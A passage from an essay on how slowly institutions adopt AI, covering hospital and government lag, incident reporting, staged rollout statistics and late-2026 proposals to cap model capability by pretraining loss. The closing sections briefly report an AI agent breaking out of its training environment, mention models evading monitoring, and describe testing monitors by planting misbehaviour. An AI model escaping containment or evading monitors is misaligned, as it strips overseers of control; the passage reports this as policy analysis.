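Their main example of a dangerous complex model is Epic's sepsis model, which doesn't fit the argument very well. Hospitals could get it from their health record supplier and used it for years before outsiders published a validation.

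The EU has also delayed part of a law that Narayanan and Kapoor cite as slowing adoption. The AI Act sets strict duties for high-risk AI, including risk management and human oversight. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit scoring and public benefits, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Banks and agencies don't have to postpone their purchases, so the amendment may delay the checks more than it delays adoption.

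Objections to their view mostly concern how unusual AI is. The Substack writer oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, accepts their points about slow diffusion but thinks they understate AI's impact. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, sets out the rival view that AI will soon automate most AI research and quickly produce systems far more capable than people. On that view, superintelligence would transform the world very soon after arriving, and an institution with a ten-year lag would still be using tools from before the change. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends the framework "unless and until" such a break occurs, for instance because AI begins to improve itself.

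Slow adoption also gives an organisation no protection against people who use AI to attack it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out in their 2026 essay that attackers don't have to go through the organisation's adoption process. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI's unforeseen dangers justify extraordinary government restrictions. They argue for resilience instead, meaning better defences and faster recovery, because they expect restrictions on models to gain a few months at most. Banks that have never bought AI need these defences as much as banks that have.

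Vaintrob, writing for the research organisation Forethought, sees lag itself as a danger. An agency that falls behind understands less of what AI companies are doing and becomes more dependent on them. If AI progress accelerates, the capability gap grows even if the lag in years stays the same. Suppose that in five successive years the best system can handle tasks that take a person 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. An agency two years behind trails by 3 hours in the third year and 12 hours in the fifth.

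Her most important argument for the order of deployment is that slow adoption now makes rushed adoption later more likely. After a crisis or a political change, an agency might cut testing short and buy from the few remaining suppliers, when the systems are more powerful and dangerous. Gradual adoption would give it time to train staff and build safeguards. She also warns that hasty adoption could let outsiders manipulate government, and that steady adoption could make officials too comfortable with AI.

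A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum wanted a fuller account in *The AI Adoption Gap* of the risks of faster adoption, beginning with governments' dependence on AI. The paper suggests preparing help outside government for use in an emergency. A LessWrong reader doubted this suggestion because an agency would still need approvals, procurement and training, which might take as long as building its own tools.

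The United States has already hurried one group of late adopters. In 2009 Congress offered hospitals payments for using electronic records, with penalties to follow, and the share with a basic system rose from about 9 per cent in 2008 to 84 per cent in 2015. Practice Fusion allegedly cheated to get its software certified for the programme. But the study of hospital deaths in those years suggests that a rush need not end badly, at least with products that had been on the market for decades. An agency hurrying to buy a model released last month would have much less experience to draw on.

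The lag in government may be shrinking, though unevenly. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that federal adoption had sped up in recent years but remained concentrated in a few large agencies. Vaintrob's warning about a sudden purchase seems to apply most to smaller agencies, because they have had the least practice with AI.

### Help for institutions that adopt late

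The least expensive help for hospitals is a list of questions to ask vendors. An issue brief from AHRQ, the US health department's agency for research on the quality of care, advises hospitals to ask how a tool is known to fail and how often it invents content, and to compare its performance after installation with the vendor's figures. It also suggests that hospitals add AI categories to incident reports and train risk managers to recognise how AI can contribute to harm or hide its source. A small hospital could add the categories to its forms in an afternoon, but comparing performance takes outcome data and an analyst.

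Accreditation could give such advice more force. In September 2025 the Joint Commission, which accredits many American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, a group of health systems and technology companies, issued joint guidance on responsible use. It covers governance, monitoring after installation, checks for bias and confidential reporting of safety events. The Commission planned to follow it with a voluntary certification. Hospitals that fear blame have a reason to seek the certificate, but also a reason to try to satisfy inspectors with paperwork alone. Many critical access hospitals are not accredited and rely on state inspections instead.

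Shared laboratories could do the testing that small hospitals can't. Nigam Shah and colleagues proposed a national network of them in the medical journal JAMA, and the Coalition for Health AI took up the idea. Some Republican members of Congress objected in 2024 that large companies in the coalition might judge their smaller competitors. The European Union funds TEF-Health, a testing network for medical AI that is coordinated by the Charité hospital in Berlin, but the network mainly serves companies developing products.

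The evidence for shared testing is indirect. For example, Mass General Brigham's group-wide sepsis model succeeded at its two critical access hospitals. A testing laboratory could find faults that occur everywhere, such as a drug list with the wrong units, but it would miss the late warnings at the eighty-bed hospital unless it copied that hospital's laboratory schedule. Some of the budget might do more good if spent on analysts who visit small hospitals.

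Laws on incident reporting are beginning to cover AI, but not the failures that small institutions most need to hear about. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law targets disasters, such as deaths from a model that escapes control. The EU's AI Act will require makers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, generally also within 15 days, but the EU has postponed this requirement. Reporting laws also miss failures that nobody recognises, and recognised failures can still go unreported, as the US inspector general found with hospital harms.

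Governments can also pay institutions to go first. In 2023 the National Health Service in England began a £21 million programme to install AI for reading chest scans at 66 hospital trusts. Researchers led by Angus Ramsay at University College London found that contracts took 4 to 10 months longer than planned. By June 2025, 18 months after the contracts should have been complete, 23 trusts were still not using the tools on patients, partly because of old computer systems and busy, sceptical staff. Hospitals did better where regional networks shared expertise and someone was assigned to manage the project.

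It matters what a payment is for. Medicare's extra fee for computer-aided mammography led to widespread use but didn't show whether the technology helped. Medicare covered the heart valve on the condition that hospitals enter their patients in a registry, which led to widespread use and also showed whether the valve helped. An early site that is paid to report its results, including embarrassing ones, has less reason to hide them.

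### Failures that no ordering reveals

Suppose a failure occurs once in 50,000 uses and staff recognise one failure in ten. A regulator allows 1,000 uses, then raises the limit tenfold at each stage.

| Uses at this stage | Average failures | Chance that staff recognise at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.2% |
| 10,000 | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100,000 | 2 | 18% |
| 1,000,000 | 20 | 86% |

There is an 80 per cent chance that the first three stages pass without anyone recognising the failure. If staff recognised half the failures instead of a tenth, the chance would fall to 33 per cent. Better checking therefore helps more than another small stage would, but even perfect checking can't reveal a failure before it happens.

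Some failures appear only when many people use a system at once. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. Narayanan and Kapoor note that automated trading is thought to have played a part, and that the crash led to new curbs on trading. Testing one firm's program would probably not have shown how it interacted with other firms' programs. Similarly, if all the hospitals in a city used one model to decide when to turn ambulances away, each could test it successfully, and they might still all turn ambulances away on the same night.

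Some harms may also appear only after long use at large scale. Koh and Sanguanmoo give the example of a side effect that becomes visible only after enough time has passed. A regulator who studies a small trial for years and a large one for weeks could miss an effect that takes years of large-scale use to appear.

High stakes can cause failures by attracting people who want to exploit the system. Fraudsters have little reason to study a bank's chatbot that only gives opening hours, but they gain one if the bank lets it approve large transfers. Years of safely giving opening hours would therefore be no evidence that the chatbot can safely approve transfers.

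Finally, the first failure may be impossible to undo. A company can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, and if an early user's mistake helps somebody release a dangerous pathogen, late adopters won't have much time to learn from it. People have to find such dangers in tests or make the harm more difficult to cause, with or without AI. Kapoor and Narayanan suggest, for example, better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which would help whether or not the customer had used AI.

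### Limits on how capable AI may become

In late 2026 the leading developers began to discuss limits on the models themselves. Unlike deciding who uses the models first, limiting them also protects institutions that never buy AI. In November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers adopt common limits and not cross each one until they are good enough at understanding and monitoring what AI does. He suggested perplexity as one of the measures. On 30 November OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, made a broader case for limits.

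Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text before the later training that turns it into an assistant, and better models score lower. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to each word (strictly, each piece of a word) that actually came next. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right word a probability of one in four would have a loss of 1.39 and a perplexity of 4.

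Under OpenAI's plan, as described in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), limits on AI capability can loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve, and a developer must show that it has enough safeguards before passing each limit. The first limit should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. But the plan does not specify where that limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

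OpenAI argues in a post that without shared rules, cautious companies will fall behind. In September an AI agent broke out of its isolated training environment. OpenAI then paused training and testing of its strongest models, and it cites the competitive cost of that pause as evidence. On the day of the post, Amodei called for a "speed limit" on AI development. He also said Anthropic was postponing the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, according to Landymore.

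Anthropic replied in detail on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's own loss figures and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix), summarises these drawbacks with figures.

| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score used by Anthropic |
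|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Nearly the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Nearly the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit based on pretraining loss would miss what a model gains from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which it practises tasks and receives rewards. It would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was more capable. Companies could get around it by training in ways that worsen the loss without weakening the model. The limit would also push them to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that depart from what people want. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement learning tasks contributed to some of its recent incidents.

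Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls the measure a good candidate for one of several. He quotes a commenter who doubts that it is exactly right for setting the pace but prefers it to counting computing power, since much recent progress comes from using computers more efficiently. In an online note, Narayanan argues instead for regulating closed-loop self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with no human step in between, because he thinks people stay in control as long as the process needs them at enough points.

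Kaplan would use other measures alongside loss, including a model's overall capability after all its training, how much AI speeds up AI research, and how well a model can evade monitoring. The last is closest to what OpenAI wants its first limit to depend on. It is also the hardest to measure from ordinary use, because a developer can count only the evasions it catches. Testers can get round this by planting known misbehaviour and counting how much of it the monitors find. Co and colleagues tested hospitals' drug warnings in much the same way, using made-up patients and unsafe orders.
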